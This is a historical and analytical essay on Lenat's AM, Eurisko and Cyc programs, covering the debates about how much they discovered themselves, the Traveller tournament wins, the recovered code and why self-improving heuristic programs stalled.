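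Yudkowsky replied that Cyc contained almost no knowledge. He proposed testing a program by replacing every English name in it with a random string of letters and seeing what it could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play exactly as before. Cyc might still understand the number four, but he thought the rest was "fake knowledge", which looked meaningful only because people could read the labels. He wrote that he would not fear Cyc with its existing architecture even if a million programmers worked on it and it ran on a computer the size of the moon.

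Hanson answered that the test was unfair to anything that works by conversation. A person who replaced every word they spoke or heard with a random one could no longer talk to anybody but would still have their knowledge.

Lenat and his colleagues had used nearly the same test on other people's programs in 1985. To show how little an ordinary expert system understood, they replaced "doctor", "patient" and "has" in the rule about the doctor's question with meaningless symbols. They proposed to fix this by connecting each symbol to so many others that its place in the network would supply its meaning. Cyc could pass part of Yudkowsky's test, since a computer derives the exceptions to the doctor's rule from the connections, not from the English spelling. Yudkowsky's deeper objection was that no number of connections among symbols amounts to knowing about real doctors.

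He tried to explain this with chimpanzees. A trainer can teach a chimpanzee to hold up signs reading "Paris", "is capital of" and "France", but cannot teach it that Paris is the capital of France, although a chimpanzee's brain is far more sophisticated than Cyc. He believed that knowledge depends on mental machinery that people overlook because they cannot observe it in themselves. Hanson replied that computers already do many things that chimpanzees cannot learn, so chimpanzees' abilities are a poor guide to what AI researchers should try first. He thought nobody yet knew whether answering encyclopedia questions was the best place to start.

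### Forty years of Cyc

Cyc's later history is a better test of this view than the argument for it. Lenat's *CYC* (1995) gives the system's size after eleven years, and Yuxi Liu's essay *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), based on extensive archival research, gives totals for the whole project.

| | Size | Work | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenat and Feigenbaum's estimate, 1987 | under 1 million frames | about 200 person-years | $50 million |
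| Lenat's account, 1995 | about 100,000 concepts and 1 million hand-written axioms | about 100 person-years | not given |
| Liu's totals, 2025 | about 30 million assertions | 2,000 person-years | $200 million |

An axiom or assertion is a single statement, but a frame collects many statements about one concept. It is therefore fairer to compare the planned million frames with the 100,000 concepts of 1995, and by that count Lenat's team had used half the planned labor to reach a tenth of the planned size. Even the number of statements is only a rough guide to how much knowledge Cyc contained. One general rule, that two kinds of animal have no members in common unless one kind includes the other, can replace about 50 million statements like "no mouse is a moose", one for each pair among ten thousand kinds.

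The table also gives some idea of whether learning ever replaced entering knowledge by hand. Up to 1995 the team had written about 10,000 axioms per person-year. If Liu's totals count the same sort of thing, the later rate was about 15,000. Better tools and more entries to copy from could easily explain the difference. If the program had begun to learn mainly by reading or making its own discoveries, the rate should have risen much more. This check is crude, because the later total may include statements that Cyc inferred for itself, and some of the later staff may have worked for customers instead of adding knowledge. But it agrees with Liu, who writes that Lenat repeatedly predicted a breakthrough to reading and independent experiments and that it never came.

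Liu concludes that Cyc failed to reach intellectual maturity and may never do so, and that the secrecy of Cycorp, the company behind it, made matters worse. He finds no evidence that Cyc has general intelligence. The secrecy weakens this point a little, since outsiders would have had trouble finding such evidence if it existed. But it weakens Cycorp's case more, because a company with a program that learned by itself would have had strong reason to show it.

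Cycorp found paying customers for Cyc. According to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia, research contracts from American government agencies supported Cyc from 1995 to 2006, and commercial work in fields including finance, energy and health care largely supported it after that. In a 1993 reply to critics that Hanson quotes, Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha called Cyc an engineering project to build a shared store of information that many programs could use, and denied that it was simply an experiment to test a hypothesis. Cyc did well enough as a product to last for decades. But Lenat had promised more than a product in 1987, and that larger promise is the one relevant to Eurisko.

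Lenat defended the approach to the end of his life. Digital Watch's *Limits of Rule-Based AI* reports that Cyc had more than 25 million rules by then. He acknowledged the rise of machine learning but believed that Cyc's understanding of the world was more logical and nuanced, and he hoped for a hybrid system combining Cyc with large language models. Such a hybrid would get much of its knowledge from a program that had learned it from text, whereas Lenat had expected Cyc to learn from text by itself.

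### Missing knowledge and hand-written knowledge

Lenat claimed that Eurisko stalled because it knew too little and, separately, that people would have to write the missing knowledge by hand. He and Feigenbaum were much surer of the general need for knowledge than of their plan for supplying it. They called the evidence overwhelming that difficult tasks require knowledge, strong that the knowledge must be broad, and only moderate for their three-stage plan. They also said that hand entry was the fastest method "in the 80's", which left open the possibility of a better method later.

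Cyc's failure counts mainly against hand entry. A large team worked for decades without reaching the point where the program took over, but a person can accept this and still think that Eurisko had too little knowledge. Stephen Wolfram, founder of the software company Wolfram Research, for example, agrees "wholeheartedly" in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023) that AI needs a great deal of built-in knowledge about the world, and then asks how anyone should encode it. Language models have since acquired a great deal of knowledge without anyone entering it fact by fact.

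Some researchers still want a successor to Cyc. In *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, a paper with more than thirty authors, Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025) write that a comprehensive, general-purpose store of knowledge remains a goal in AI. Their call for a new one suggests that Cyc never became the shared foundation Lenat had in mind, or the source that Hanson expected others to import from.

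Cyc's record also somewhat weakens the idea that Eurisko lacked only knowledge. Eurisko began its work in mathematics with about 200 concepts, and by 1995 Cyc had about 100,000. If only a lack of knowledge had been holding back discovery, one would expect some sign by then that it was speeding up. Lenat could answer that 100,000 concepts were still only a tenth of what people know, which was less than the smallest share he had thought might be enough. That answer was reasonable in 1995, but it became harder to defend with each million assertions added to Cyc, unless he could also say how many more it would need.

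## How much of the work Eurisko did itself

Admirers of Eurisko's design and people who think it needed more knowledge usually agree that the program made discoveries of its own. Sceptics are less sure, because a programmer can make a program look cleverer than it is. A programmer who knows the answer in advance may write a rule that leads straight to it, perhaps without meaning to, or may pick a few good results out of a long printout and forget the rest. Sceptics had the same doubts about AM, whose methods Eurisko inherited.

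### What the thesis on AM left out

Ritchie and Hanna (1984) wrote in *AM: a case study in AI methodology* that AM performed impressively but its techniques were obscure. They thought AI researchers often built large programs without saying clearly what theory the programs contained, which gave later researchers little to build on.

Lenat's thesis described AM's heuristics informally, so a reader can't tell from those descriptions how much of the work the program did itself. Suppose one heuristic is to look for an interesting special case of a concept. The program must contain some test of what is interesting, and if its author wrote that test with prime numbers in mind, the author has already done much of the work of finding them.

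Ritchie and Hanna found many places where the thesis did not explain what the program did. By October 1982, well before their critique appeared in print, Lenat had drafted an answer that went through their points. In it he admitted that looking over his old code made him shudder. He strongly agreed with the moral of the critique, but wished Ritchie and Hanna had dissected somebody else's program.

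| Ritchie and Hanna's point | Lenat's answer in his draft |
|---|---|
| It was unclear how AM handled the rules that suggest new tasks. | He kept them in one big list. When the priority of the top task fell below a threshold, AM ran them all. |
| Rules for judging interest should have been stored with those for filling in a concept's worth. | They should have been, and he wished he had thought of it. |
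| Some headings in the thesis's list of rules were wrong. | They were, and his critics had worked out the right ones. |
| It was unclear how a rule could depend on what AM had already tried. | AM ran the relevant rules in order and then ran them again, keeping a detailed record of its work on the task. |
| The thesis mentioned rules "blended together" in the Lisp code. | He had often written several related rules as one lump, so in a sense AM had about 150 rules, not 243. |
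| Some parts of the program were "hacks". | These held knowledge about writing Interlisp code, and nothing specific to mathematics. |

Much of this is only untidiness. Lenat argued that the thesis could not have been too sloppy, because his critics had guessed the right answers to their first batch of questions. But the number of rules matters, because a list of 243 pieces of advice makes AM's knowledge look more evenly divided than it was. Some of the 150 lumps of code were very large, which left more room for special cases.

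The hacks matter even more, because if they had steered AM towards particular mathematical results, its discoveries would have been largely Lenat's. He denied that they had, and regretted calling them hacks. He may well have been right, but readers who had only the thesis had to trust him.

Lenat's general defence was that the thesis had described AM's control mechanism correctly and that its only fault was giving too little detail about the rules. That is a significant concession, because any hidden help would be in the rules. The obscure passages his critics cited covered how AM wrote and tested small Lisp programs, which he said was central to why it worked. The thesis was therefore unclear on one of its most important points. He did not try to answer the critics' main plea, for more scientific standards of reporting.

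Lenat and John Seely Brown replied to the critique in the same issue of the journal with *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*. They attributed AM's success mainly to how well Lisp suited mathematics. They also asked "where the meaning really resides" in a program's discoveries.

Some of the criticism may have rested on misreadings. Paraprogramming Dispatches' *Some documents on AM and EURISKO*, a blog post that collects Lenat's papers, attributes several misunderstandings to his decision to describe AM in informal pseudocode. In his draft, Lenat corrects his critics on a few points, such as what he meant by blending rules. But his description left out so much that their misreadings are understandable.

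AM's discovery of numbers shows why the question about meaning matters. Once AM had its test for whether two lists had the same length, a heuristic called Canonize looked for a way to convert lists so that any two that passed the test would become equal. It replaced every element with the symbol T, so (A B C) and (X Y Z) both became (T T T). Lists of Ts behave much like whole numbers, and Lenat named them "Numbers".

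Haase, who partly reimplemented AM and Eurisko, argued that Lenat supplied an important part of AM's discovery of numbers when he named it. To a person, (T T T) stands for what any three things have in common, but AM had only a special kind of list. Haase granted that this complaint could be called merely philosophical, and AM did go on to define addition and multiplication on its lists of Ts, which a name alone could not have done.

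Haase also found that AM used Canonize only once, when it had to get from sets to arithmetic. This makes the supposedly general heuristic look a little like something put there for that purpose. Haase did not accuse Lenat of this. He attributed the single use to the way Canonize worked, which prevented it from doing anything with its own results.

### Rediscovering arithmetic by brute force

By 1987, Lenat had attributed AM's successes and failures first to its heuristics, then to its representation of concepts, and finally to how little it knew about the world. Dietterich (1987) complained in *Lenat's AM program* that nobody had rigorously tested any of these explanations.

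His own hypothesis was that AM's operations for making new concepts happened to produce a great many interesting ones. If so, AM's heuristics were not very important, because a program that tried every operation would find the same concepts in a practical amount of time. He expected brute force to take only polynomially more steps than a guided search. If a guided search took 100 steps, for example, an unguided one might take 100², or 10,000, which a computer can manage. If the number of steps grew exponentially, it might take 2¹⁰⁰, which no computer could manage.

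Dietterich had some evidence from Weimin Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon University, who had devised a set of operators and applied them by brute force. Shen's program rediscovered addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, doubling, halving, squares, square roots, powers, logarithms and repeated exponentiation. It never edited the internal definitions of its starting concepts, so its success didn't depend on short Lisp code either.

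This is evidence against the idea that AM needed its heuristics to find arithmetic. But Shen already knew what AM had found, and so could have chosen operators that lead to it. Dietterich's list also doesn't include prime numbers or any conjectures about them, which were among AM's most admired results.

Brute force probably works only for a few rounds. Haase pointed out that combining a modest set of concepts once gives a manageable number of new ones, but that the number grows exponentially if the program can keep combining the results. With 100 concepts and one operation that joins any two, the first round gives about 10,000 candidates and the second about 100 million. So AM could have made its early discoveries without heuristics and still have needed them to go much further.

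The two sides also disagreed about what AM did. Lenat described its basic actions as changes to Lisp code, while Dietterich wrote that AM very rarely used such mutations. Anyone able to run AM could have settled this by counting them.

The same doubt applies to Eurisko's fleets. Lenat chose how the program could alter a fleet. If those alterations led easily to good fleets, the heuristics Eurisko wrote may have contributed little.

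### The morning reviews and the 60/40 split

Lenat reviewed Eurisko's heuristics in the morning, after about every 12 hours of machine time. He deleted bad ones and rewarded those he "understood and liked". At that rate, 1,300 hours of processor time comes to a little over a hundred reviews. Each battle took about 8 minutes, so Eurisko fought roughly 90 battles between reviews.

A hundred reviews are enough to influence a search substantially. If Lenat deleted a misleading rule on the third morning, every later run benefited. But he could also have done harm by deleting useful rules that he found hard to understand. He published no record of what he deleted, so nobody can say how often he was right.

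Lenat's figure of about 60 percent for his own share of the credit is an estimate, not a measurement. He gives it right after describing the reviews, so he was presumably thinking mainly of them. He does not say whether it also covers typing in the rules of the game or writing Eurisko.

Lenat's description of who did what seems to give the program more credit than the estimate does. He writes that Eurisko came up with all the innovative designs and design rules and recognised the importance of most of them, and that he recognised the importance of the rest. He says he also caught occasional errors in the rules that Eurisko would have corrected eventually, after wasting an enormous amount of time. On this account, much of his work saved computer time, which was scarce in 1981 but is cheap now.

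A commenter under *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win*, a 2013 post discussed below, thought that even 40 percent was probably too high a share for Eurisko, since Lenat was trying to promote his software. This is possible, although Lenat could have credited the program with more than half if promotion had been his main aim. The commenter credited Lenat with the win and thought he had used Eurisko for calculations that would have been tedious by hand, but still considered such a partnership valuable in itself.

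Lenat considered the percentages less important than the fact that neither he nor Eurisko could have won alone. If this is true, however, it is hard to say what the percentages mean. One method economists use to divide credit, the Shapley value, averages what each partner adds over every order in which they could join. Here, whichever partner joins second adds the whole win, so each gets exactly half the credit, however much work either did.

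Lenat writes that nobody connected with the program had played the game, or even seen anyone play it, and that there were no practice rounds. It is therefore plausible that he couldn't have won without a computer's help. But nothing in his account rules out that he would have done equally well with a program that simulated battles and learned nothing.

Lenat also contributed to Eurisko's other work. The program discovered most of its concepts in number theory, but Lenat later refined them by hand, for instance by replacing a slow method of factoring with a fast one. AM had a rule that raised the priority of any task involving something the user had recently mentioned. Human involvement was sensible in programs meant to work with people, but it means that a list of discoveries can't show how much the program would have found on its own.

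### Was simulation enough to win Traveller?

Luck probably doesn't explain the tournament wins. Each tournament had six rounds, and a player who lost once was out. If every match had been even, one player's chance of winning both tournaments would have been 1 in 4,096. Lenat's fleets had some advantage, but it may not have come from heuristics that improve heuristics.

*Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques* proposed trying to match the win using standard machine learning and genetic programming, which breeds programs or designs by mutating them and keeping the best. The poster suspected that the win "tells us more about TCS than about EURISKO". Since the fleets largely decided the battles, perhaps anyone who simulated enough battles would have found a winning fleet. If the standard techniques matched Lenat's win, there would be no need to rebuild Eurisko,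 but failure would be evidence that Eurisko had something special about it.

Commenters gave reasons to expect the standard methods to succeed. One imagined that players spent most of a Traveller match rolling dice and looking up the results, so a program that did only this would let its owner play far more games than anyone else. He remembered that the strength of Australia in the board game Risk became much easier to notice once people could play the game on computers. Another commenter believed that most Traveller players had entered the tournament to role-play, while Lenat had entered to win.

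The early stages of Eurisko's search also look fairly easy. Random changes soon led towards more, smaller and better-armoured ships, and when every small step in the same direction brings an improvement, a simple program can follow the trend without understanding it. The human runner-up of 1981 arrived at a similar fleet, apparently without any help from Eurisko.

Lenat thought a simpler method was unlikely to work, because there were far too many possible fleets to search systematically or by random sampling. He was right about random sampling, but evolutionary search starts from the best designs found so far, so it can do well in an enormous space if good designs lead to better ones.

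The designers' linear programming model had favoured about 20 huge ships, which is the strongest evidence that the problem was hard. The designers probably wouldn't have recommended such a fleet if a swarm of smaller ships had beaten it in a few runs.

But linear programming is very different from simulating battles. It assumes that costs and benefits add up in proportion, so ten guns are worth ten times as much as one. In Traveller, a gun that can't get through the enemy's armour is worthless however many you have, and a giant gun that destroys one ship per shot does more damage to an enemy with expensive ships. The best fleet also depends on what the opponent brings. A model that left these things out could easily miss a weakness that would be obvious after a few hundred simulated battles. The designers' failure therefore shows that linear programming was not enough, but simulation might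 still have been.

Eurisko's own rules provide some evidence. They included very general methods such as hill climbing, which makes a small change and keeps it if the result improves. Lenat reports that few of these methods produced anything useful, and that their Worth was therefore fairly low. He found that coming up with a specific heuristic for a new situation was usually more efficient. This is close to the comparison that the 2013 post asked for, but he gives no separate figures for Traveller and does not say how much time the simple methods were given. His experiment with simulated evolution, in which random changes made almost no progress, also suggests that simple methods did poorly, but he gives no figures for that either.

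The unhittable lifeboat is the best candidate for something that plain evolution would have missed. It turned up in a poor fleet, so a program that keeps only winning fleets would have discarded it. To use the accident, Lenat or Eurisko had to identify the ship that had prevented the defeat and include one like it in a better fleet. Evolutionary search could still have found the same ship if it scored a draw above a loss and mixed parts of different fleets. Lenat also recognised the importance of some discoveries himself but didn't list them, so the lifeboat may have been one of those.

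Some sceptics also distrust Lenat as a witness. They point out that several of his anecdotes are hard to reconcile with the game's rules, and find it absurd that people would travel to a tournament and then resign after a round or less. One of them argues that a fleet with no weapons left counted as beaten, so an unarmed lifeboat could not have saved it. That objection is weaker than it sounds, because Lenat planned to keep the rest of the fleet in reserve for repairs, and the small ships in the published list carried missiles. Still, a few unreliable anecdotes are a reason for caution about claims that only Lenat could check, such as how the program arrived at an idea. They don't cast doubt on the fleet list, which the game's magazine printed.

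No completed replication seems to have followed the 2013 proposal. The person who posted it was a self-described novice programmer, and readers warned that newcomers who try to write simulators for real games usually take on too much. It was also unclear how to measure success, since the tournament had apparently ended long before and nobody had an archive of the other entries. The poster planned to begin by checking whether a program's best fleet resembled Eurisko's.

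A resemblance between the new program's fleet and Eurisko's would be weak evidence, because a programmer who has read the winning list may build a simulator that favours such ships, and a very different fleet might be just as good. A modern computer can also fight millions of battles, so a success today would show that simulation can produce a winning Traveller fleet, but not that it could have done so on Lenat's machines. To show that, the new program would have to win after about 10,000 battles.

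Failure would also be hard to interpret, since a beginner's program might fail to find a winning fleet because the beginner made a mistake. Eurisko would begin to look special only if a few standard methods, written by people who know them well, failed when given as many battles as Eurisko had.

### What the recovered code has shown so far

Until 2023, people arguing about Eurisko mostly argued about Lenat's descriptions of it. He had invited readers of his 1976 thesis to "steal" AM and listed the four files they would need, but he did not share Eurisko's code. In later decades, when asked about the programs, he said he hadn't kept a copy of either.

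White_Flame found AM and Eurisko in the archive of Stanford files in November 2023 and reports that AM had its own area there. The files for Eurisko and Traveller were less clearly separated and took more searching. A rough guide to them existed by January 2024. The code was dense and often uncommented, but White_Flame thought it might be complete.

The enthusiast who got Eurisko running, seveno4, used Medley, a revived version of Xerox's Interlisp system. Following the instructions in seveno4's repository, a user compiles and loads the program, turns on its graphics with a command called Snazzy, and starts it. A setting from 0 to 100 determines how much it prints about its work.

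This refutes the crudest version of the sceptics' case, that there had never been a real program, but it does little to settle the rest. A program that loads and prints messages may discover nothing interesting without somebody to guide it. seveno4's repository contains no reports of discoveries, and as of 2026 nobody seems to have published a study of which heuristics the code contains or what it finds when it runs without guidance.

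It's also uncertain whether the recovered program is the version that won the tournaments. The Traveller runs took place on Xerox 1100 workstations, but the archived files come from a Stanford computer. Lenat may have copied his latest work to that computer, or the recovered program may be an earlier version and the later one may be lost. The archive's Traveller files don't settle this, since one of them is only a draft of rule changes for the tournament.

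Readers can check the files against Lenat's paper, which names all 146 units he added for Traveller and numbers the three heuristics for managing simulated battles. If the files contain all of these, somebody could probably run the fleet design again. If most are missing, a programmer would have to rewrite them from the published rulebooks, so the result would be partly a new program.

A saved copy of Eurisko's units from the time of the tournaments would be even more valuable. Each unit recorded its creator, so a historian could separate the heuristics Lenat typed in from those the program wrote. But the copy would not show which heuristics Lenat had deleted, or how his rewards had changed the scores of the others.

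The recovered AM files could help with the older dispute, because a programmer can now read the rules that Lenat described too briefly, check whether any of the hacks point towards particular mathematical results, and count how often AM edits its own definitions. Feigenbaum's papers at Stanford also include an unpublished three-page outside review of Eurisko (Hayes-Roth, 1983).

### Running the contest again without Lenat

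The most direct way to separate Lenat's work from the program's would be to repeat the fleet design without him. One version of Eurisko would run as he described it. A second would start with the same heuristics but could not change them or write new ones. The third program would be a simple evolutionary one with no heuristics, which would mutate fleets at random and keep those that won. All three would use the same simulator, start from the same fleet of twenty large ships, and run 10,000 battles each. Nobody would look at the results until the end.

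Each program should run many times, because a lucky accident like the lifeboat could decide any one run. The experimenters would then have the finished fleets fight a fixed set of opponents, including conventional fleets and the published winning fleet from 1981.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The evolutionary program does as well as the full Eurisko. | Traveller was open to simulation, and the heuristics added little. |
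| Both versions of Eurisko do equally well and beat the evolutionary program. | The heuristics mattered, but mainly those that Lenat wrote. |
| The full Eurisko beats both of the others. | The heuristics that the program learned gave it an advantage. |
| None of them finds a fleet nearly as good as that of 1981. | Lenat's reviews were essential, or the rebuilt program differs from the original. |

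The experimenters could distinguish between the two explanations in the last row by adding runs in which a person who has never seen the winning fleet reviews the heuristics every 90 battles. If the fleets became much better, the improvement would be the first measurement of how much Lenat's morning reviews had contributed.

Changing the rules would make the test harder and more informative. The experimenters could ban repairs and make large weapons cheaper, then test one copy of Eurisko with its learned heuristics and one without them. Each copy could fight about 1,260 battles, as many as one machine could run, at 8 minutes each, in the week Lenat said he had with the final rules of 1982. If the copy with the heuristics did no better, the program had learned only how to win one version of the game, and the second victory would need another explanation, perhaps that Lenat himself had learned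 to look for loopholes.

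## Why Eurisko and similar programs stopped improving

Eurisko didn't go on to anything greater after the fleets, whoever deserves the credit for them. It is hard to say when it slowed down, because Lenat's main paper gives totals for whole runs and doesn't show how often the program found something useful as a run went on. AM's decline is better documented, so anyone explaining why Eurisko stalled has to rely partly on AM and other programs with similar aims.

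Lenat later blamed a lack of everyday knowledge, while Yudkowsky blamed a lack of insight. The details of the programs suggest four more specific causes. Edits to definitions produce fewer useful results as the definitions get longer. A new subject needs new vocabulary, which is hard to invent. A program may be unable to tell good rules from bad ones without too much computation. And changes to the program's own machinery tend to break it. All four problems could have occurred at once, but each needs a different fix.

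### Longer definitions, fewer useful edits

AM edited definitions without understanding them. This worked for SetOfSets, whose definition is two lines long, but much less well once definitions reached half a page. Lenat calls brevity "a key attribute" of this kind of blind exploration, because a program with little knowledge of its subject can still find useful short expressions by chance fairly often.

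The longer a definition is, the less likely it may be to survive editing, and the chance can fall quickly. As an example with invented numbers, suppose an edited definition works only if every line still works, and each line independently has a 95 percent chance of still working. The chance that a definition of n lines still works is then 0.95ⁿ.

| Lines | Chance that the edited version works | Average tries for one working version |
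|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 1.2 |
| 10 | 60% | 1.7 |
| 25 | 28% | 3.6 |
| 60 | 5% | 22 |

Lenat's pieces of heuristic code averaged 60 lines before he split them into slots and 3 lines afterwards. On these numbers, if lines of code were independent, splitting them made an edit almost 19 times as likely to produce a working version, though a working version may still be useless. In real code, the chance of a working edit falls faster with length when the code is tangled, because one change can upset many lines at once, and more slowly when its parts are well separated.

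Useful edits can become rarer even if definitions stay short. Lenat reports that Eurisko's "new" concepts were very often equivalent to ones it already had. To catch these duplicates, the program compared the slots that defined each concept, ignoring the order of conditions joined by AND. It could also run two procedures on the same inputs and check whether the answers agreed. This saved Eurisko from studying the same idea twice, but it had still spent time producing the duplicate. Duplicates probably become more common as a program works through the easy ideas in a subject.

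Short definitions may be necessary for this kind of search, but Eurisko's work in mathematics suggests that they aren't enough. Lenat had shortened the code in the heuristics by then, and the program still found no powerful new heuristic specific to sets or numbers.

Lenat lists four things that could have rescued AM: new editing operations, new heuristics to guide the edits, new slots or programming primitives that would make definitions short again, and a good way of working with a human expert. He had built Eurisko to supply new heuristics, but by 1983 he thought the last two remedies were the most powerful. Since a human expert was little help in fields that had no experts, the main remedy there was new slots, which he hadn't considered until 1979, three years after he conceived Eurisko. So Lenat, who had the idea of heuristics that improve heuristics, came to think that the language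 they were written in mattered more.

### Vocabulary for a new subject

Lenat and Brown's main explanation was that Eurisko needed a language in which useful heuristics would be as short as mathematical ideas are in Lisp. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Doug Lenat* (2023), they say that most of the attention had gone to one obstacle to building large AI programs, the lack of good tools for entering knowledge. They thought that finding a suitable representation as the program went along was just as serious a problem, and they were trying to get Eurisko to extend its own set of slots whenever it opened up a new field.

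This obstacle should recur in each new field. Slots such as Gates and DopedRegions shorten descriptions of microchips but not of warships. A program that enters a new field has to describe it in terms from other fields, so its definitions are long and most of its edits fail until it finds better terms. Lenat expected Eurisko to end up working hard without making progress if it couldn't keep adding slots.

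In mathematics, Eurisko added 7 kinds of slot for 11 heuristics, more than four times its average rate of one for every seven heuristics. Mathematics was also the field where its new heuristics disappointed Lenat, so perhaps its vocabulary fit that field poorly. But these numbers are too small to be strong evidence, and three of the seven kinds of slot only recorded that a new function was close to something dull.

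The slots Eurisko invented also seem to have been of a fairly easy kind. In Lenat's examples, when a slot had too many entries, the program sorted them into groups. A harder kind of change came up in the chip work, when Gibbons told the team to describe paths for current instead of moving charges. Sorting the entries in a slot called Parts would not have led to that change. Lenat reports no case in which Eurisko made such a change itself.

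Haase agreed with Lenat and Brown that the match between Lisp and mathematics explained AM's first steps, but he thought AM also needed a way to produce terms for the later ones. The first form of Cyrano, his own version of Eurisko, reproduced about half of AM's reported performance in the mid-1980s. Haase pointed out that multiplication was one edit away from AM's starting concepts and the operation that finds a number's divisors was five, so an exhaustive search would eventually have found both. He was more impressed that AM had defined numbers and primes as concepts and then used them to look for more.

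Haase called programs of this kind inquisitive, meaning that they add to the vocabulary in which they search. They can continue only if the results of one round can serve as starting material for the next. Haase therefore concluded that the program must record each new concept where later steps can find it, and that each concept must be one that the program's own rules for forming concepts can work on.

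Some of AM's heuristics met both requirements. One defined the overlap of two classes as a new class when some but not most members of the first also belonged to the second. According to Haase, AM used it when it found that some factorisations of numbers were pairs, and this led it to the primes. Another heuristic restricted an operation to an interesting special case. With it, AM restricted addition to primes, examined the sums, and arrived at Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The results were ordinary classes and operations, so AM could apply the same heuristics to them.

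Canonize, the heuristic that took AM from sets to numbers, met neither requirement. It started with a strict test p, such as whether two lists are equal, and a looser test r, such as whether they have the same length. It then looked for a conversion f for which

r(x, y) is true exactly when p(f(x), f(y)) is true.

AM's Canonize heuristic converted lists to a standard form by replacing every element with T. This relied on grouping lists by length, but AM never recorded that grouping as a concept, so no other heuristic could examine it. Canonize's code could also recognise only a handful of groupings, those produced by simple changes to a list such as reordering or deleting elements. The lists of Ts, which served as AM's whole numbers, had no structure left for the code to work on, so Canonize couldn't help AM go on to fractions or vectors. Haase thought that heuristics like Canonize contributed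 significantly to AM's failure.

This case distinguishes Haase's explanation from Lenat and Brown's better than anything else in the two programs. A list of Ts is about as short and simple as a Lisp structure can be, and AM still got stuck there. AM needed a version of Canonize that could use its own results, so shorter code would not have helped.

Lenat let heuristics about heuristics fix mismatches as they appeared, while Haase tried to prevent them by building every new concept out of old ones with a few standard operations, such as taking the intersection of two classes. He also stopped using slots. Cyrano's replacement for Canonize made a class of all the lists of each length, and an operation on lists could carry over to these classes. For example, joining a list of two items to a list of three gives a list of five, so joining becomes addition. Haase expected the new version to find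 further groupings among these classes, but in 1987 it had not yet done so.

Kenneth Haase, who wrote Cyrano, still saw value in Lenat's approach. He thought the best of Eurisko's heuristics about heuristics had ended up describing much the same general patterns that he had built into Cyrano. He also thought that a program with an ever-growing supply of legitimate concepts would still need such heuristics to choose among them, and that its performance would decline until it revised how it searched.

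Cyrano's limits support this. Haase had a straightforward way to generate new concepts that the program could use, but he admitted that Cyrano had not advanced far enough for him to learn how to prune them. Its one filter tested a grouping on a random sample and rejected it if the groups were too large to distinguish much. He called his other ideas for pruning speculation. His repair may well have removed the fault in Canonize, but Cyrano then needed a way to choose which of its many concepts deserved attention.

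### Telling good rules from bad ones

Testing a rule about ships could mean testing a dozen ships, and the time required multiplies with each further level. Suppose one 8-minute battle is enough to judge a ship, and judging anything more general takes a dozen trials at the level below. Testing a rule about ships then takes 96 minutes, testing a rule for writing such rules takes about 19 hours, and testing a rule one level above that takes nearly 10 days.

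Lenat's figures allow a rough estimate of how long Eurisko took to find useful heuristics. When it repeated AM's work on sets, it spent about half its time on useful concepts, a quarter on bad ones, and a quarter trying to produce heuristics and slots. If the same split held for the 500 hours of mathematics, 125 hours went into the 11 heuristics and 7 slots, or about 7 hours for each success. The other 375 hours produced about 182 interesting concepts, or roughly 2 hours for each. So a useful heuristic or slot took perhaps three times as long to produce as a useful concept. This is a slow way to improve a program, but it could still be worthwhile if a good heuristic saves many hours later.

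Eurisko also sometimes assigned credit and blame badly, as with H59 and the energy guns. If a program often rewards the wrong rules, it will use bad rules to write new ones.

This problem was already visible in one of the first attempts to get a computer to program itself. R. M. Friedberg ran the experiment in the summer of 1957 at IBM's research centre in Poughkeepsie, New York, as The Harvard Crimson reported the following January. He used an IBM 704 to simulate a tiny computer called Herman, together with a "teacher" and a "learner". The teacher checked whether Herman's program had produced the right answer. The learner kept alternative instructions for each place in the program and favoured the one most often associated with success, as Friedberg explained in 1958. He described the results as "limited success". Herman failed several hundred thousand times before it first succeeded at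 one of the simplest tasks Friedberg could think of.

In *A Learning Machine*, Friedberg, Dunham and North (1959) tried to improve an earlier learning machine. They compared versions with and without scores for individual instructions and concluded that the scores could help a machine learn. Minsky (1961), in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, disagreed. He noted that the first machine had taken about a thousand times longer than expected from pure chance, and that the improvements had only brought it close to chance. He suspected that the improvements worked by making the search more random. The real successes came when the researchers divided a problem into parts and had the machine solve them in order, without using the scores.

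Minsky blamed the failure of Friedberg's learner on credit assignment. An instruction that copies a number from one place to another may be essential in one program and ruin another, so a record of how often it has appeared in successful programs is little help in deciding whether it belongs in the next one. Credit has to go to groups of instructions that do a job together, and the learner had no way to identify them.

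Friedberg designed Herman so that any sequence of instructions would run, which meant that edits could not crash it. Its programs were also short. Herman still did worse than chance, so having short code that is hard to break is not enough for a program to improve if it has no way to identify which changes help.

Waterman (1968), in *Machine Learning of Heuristics*, had much better results with a Stanford program that learned when and how much to bet in draw poker. Its heuristics were an ordered list of rules. Each rule gave a decision to make if a condition held, based on facts such as the strength of the hand and the size of the pot. Before training, the program's only rule was to decide at random. When it made a bad decision, a trainer supplied a better one and indicated which facts were relevant. The program then widened the condition of an existing rule or wrote a new rule.

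Training continued until the program played five hands in a row without a decision the trainer found unacceptable. This took 30 corrections from a human trainer, or 29 from a second program that had been given good rules. The program trained by the second program ended up with nine fewer rules than its trainer and played almost as well. Waterman judged his programs to be roughly as good as an experienced person.

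He also had the program learn without a trainer. After a hand, it used the opponent's cards and some axioms about poker to work out what it should have done. This took 57 corrections, even though the program had only four kinds of decision to learn instead of eight, and it improved less than with a trainer. Part of the trouble was that the right bet depended on cards hidden during play, so two situations could call for different bets even when the program had the same information in both.

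One program of the 1960s learned useful heuristics quickly, probably because a trainer gave it specific feedback about what was wrong with a particular bet. Eurisko usually learned only that one fleet had beaten another, and had to infer which of dozens of differences between them was responsible.

Waterman's program changed its rules but not how it learned them. He supplied a table that specified how each fact mattered to each decision, and the program always adjusted its rules in the same ways. He proposed that it learn the table as well. But then a bad bet might mean that an entry in the table was wrong or that the program was using the wrong facts, and it would have to determine which to change. Waterman recognised this as the credit assignment problem, which he called "extremely difficult and heretofore unsolved", and it arose as soon as he considered letting the program alter part of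 its own learning method.

He did not think the problem was fatal. Since the program later revised or removed bad rules, it only had to assign blame well enough to correct mistakes at least as fast as it made them. A better design might meet that requirement.

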